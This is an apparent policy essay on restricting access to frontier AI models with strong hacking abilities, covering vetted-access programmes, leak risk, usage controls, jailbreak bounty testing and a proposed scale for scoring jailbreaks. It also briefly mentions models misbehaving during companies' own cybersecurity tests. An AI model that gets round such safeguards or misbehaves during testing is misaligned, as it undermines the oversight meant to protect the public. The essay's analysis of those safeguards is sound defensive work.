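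Nobody knows how long defenders have before an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at hacking. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones. If that range held for hacking skills, such a model would arrive between September 2026 and February 2028. The earlier part of the range is more likely, since the gap was expected to shrink.

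Restricted models also lose their lead over other models from the same company. In the comparison accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6% on a test of cyber skills, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Anthropic's vetting programme now also covers the cyber abilities of its Opus and Sonnet models, so it restricts a set of abilities more than a particular model.

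The argument about repairs is weaker for biology because a software company can fix a flaw in days, but nobody can make a population immune to a new virus in nine weeks. The main reason to give biologists early access is the value of their research, which could produce new treatments, and that value has to justify the risk to people outside the laboratory.

Developers can also share the benefits of a frontier model for cyber defence without giving anyone direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background on a fixed task. The customer receives a suggested patch or a security alert but can't give the model other instructions. Because the product's design provides the protection, a small firm with no certified specialists can use it too.

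### Objections to trusted access

Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and former security chief of Facebook, argued in June that the government had no factual basis for its action against Fable 5. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic's tests support him, since several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5's safeguards activate. Every model tested could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

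Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and Stamos works for an AI security company, so neither is neutral. But they made the right comparison, because restricting a model reduces risk only to the extent that the model offers attackers something they can't get elsewhere. That makes their objection much weaker against the restrictions on Mythos, which found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for decades.

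Another complaint is that trusted access gives a few companies an unfair advantage. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that selective access helps developers make money from models they consider risky. Starting with large technology companies was sensible if the aim was to protect as many users as possible. But a small hospital may have custom software that Apple and Microsoft will never examine, and few staff who could examine it.

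Anthropic has tried to reduce the inequality, for example with $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. But in September it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, although hospitals in other countries face the same attackers. The company was discussing wider access with the government at the time.

Applicants also depend on the judgement of a company or an official. Anthropic can withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but only to the same company. The government's decisions can be more abrupt. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the June suspension frustrated cybersecurity and technology companies, which had hoped to use the models for defence.

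The developers want a more predictable process. Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and in April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body would help applicants most if it also explained refusals and heard appeals, as a professional licensing board does.

Leaks are harder to prevent, because approving one organisation means trusting many people. If Google's 650 partners each gave 20 employees access, 13,000 people would have it. If each of them had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing or selling that access, there would be a 73% chance that at least one did. The 20 employees and the 1 in 10,000 chance are invented figures, but even very careful vetting would leave some risk in a group that large.

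Developers therefore add technical controls. Anthropic limits the number of users at the higher levels, requires organisations to replace their access keys at least weekly, and by default keeps 30 days of traffic to look for misuse. The June suspension showed that Anthropic could also switch a model off for everyone. None of these controls would help if someone stole the weights and ran the model on their own computers.

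### From vetted users to the public

A trial with vetted users gives good evidence of what vetted users do. Glasswing showed that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in real software. A trial can also reveal accidents in professional work if the partners look for them and report them.

Releasing a model to vetted users first provides little evidence about people who want to cause harm, because the vetting is meant to exclude them. It also can't show how well the public version's cyber safeguards work, since the Glasswing partners use the model with those safeguards off. Anthropic tested the safeguards by inviting people to attack Fable 5. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Outsiders who were offered rewards for finding one found none in more than 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a success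 rate as high as about one per 330 hours. The UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

The public also uses models for things that security teams don't. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its report on the models' safety tests, notes that responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. Two hundred organisations looking for software flaws would hardly ever have such discussions. As with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, people find this kind of problem only if they test for it.

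Good behaviour by the users doesn't guarantee good behaviour by the model either, as the incidents during companies' own cybersecurity tests in 2026 demonstrated.

Companies have published conditions for widening access, but these are hard to measure. In April, Anthropic said that it first needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, from early June, stated that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards yet. About a week later, Anthropic judged its new safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. It had been working on them for months, so both statements may have been sincere, but an outsider couldn't have predicted the decision from the published condition. Schenck reports that Google set a similar condition for Argon and would expand access once it was convinced that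 the model was sufficiently robust.

The most specific criteria so far are in a scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, with a high score if it could significantly speed up even experts
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
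- how easily someone could learn the technique

Anthropic proposes using the scores to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but they could also serve as a condition for release. For example, a developer might commit to widening access only if skilled testers find no jailbreak above a certain score in 5,000 hours. This would give developers a limit they know in advance, as rocket operators already have.

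Özcan and colleagues want release decisions for open-weight models to depend on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure. For models that find software flaws, developers could demonstrate safety partly by measuring what share of the serious flaws found by vetted users have a fix, and what share of affected computers have installed it. If a developer published both figures and set targets for them before giving vetted users access, outsiders could tell whether it was widening access because the fixes were in place or because a competitor had just launched a new model.
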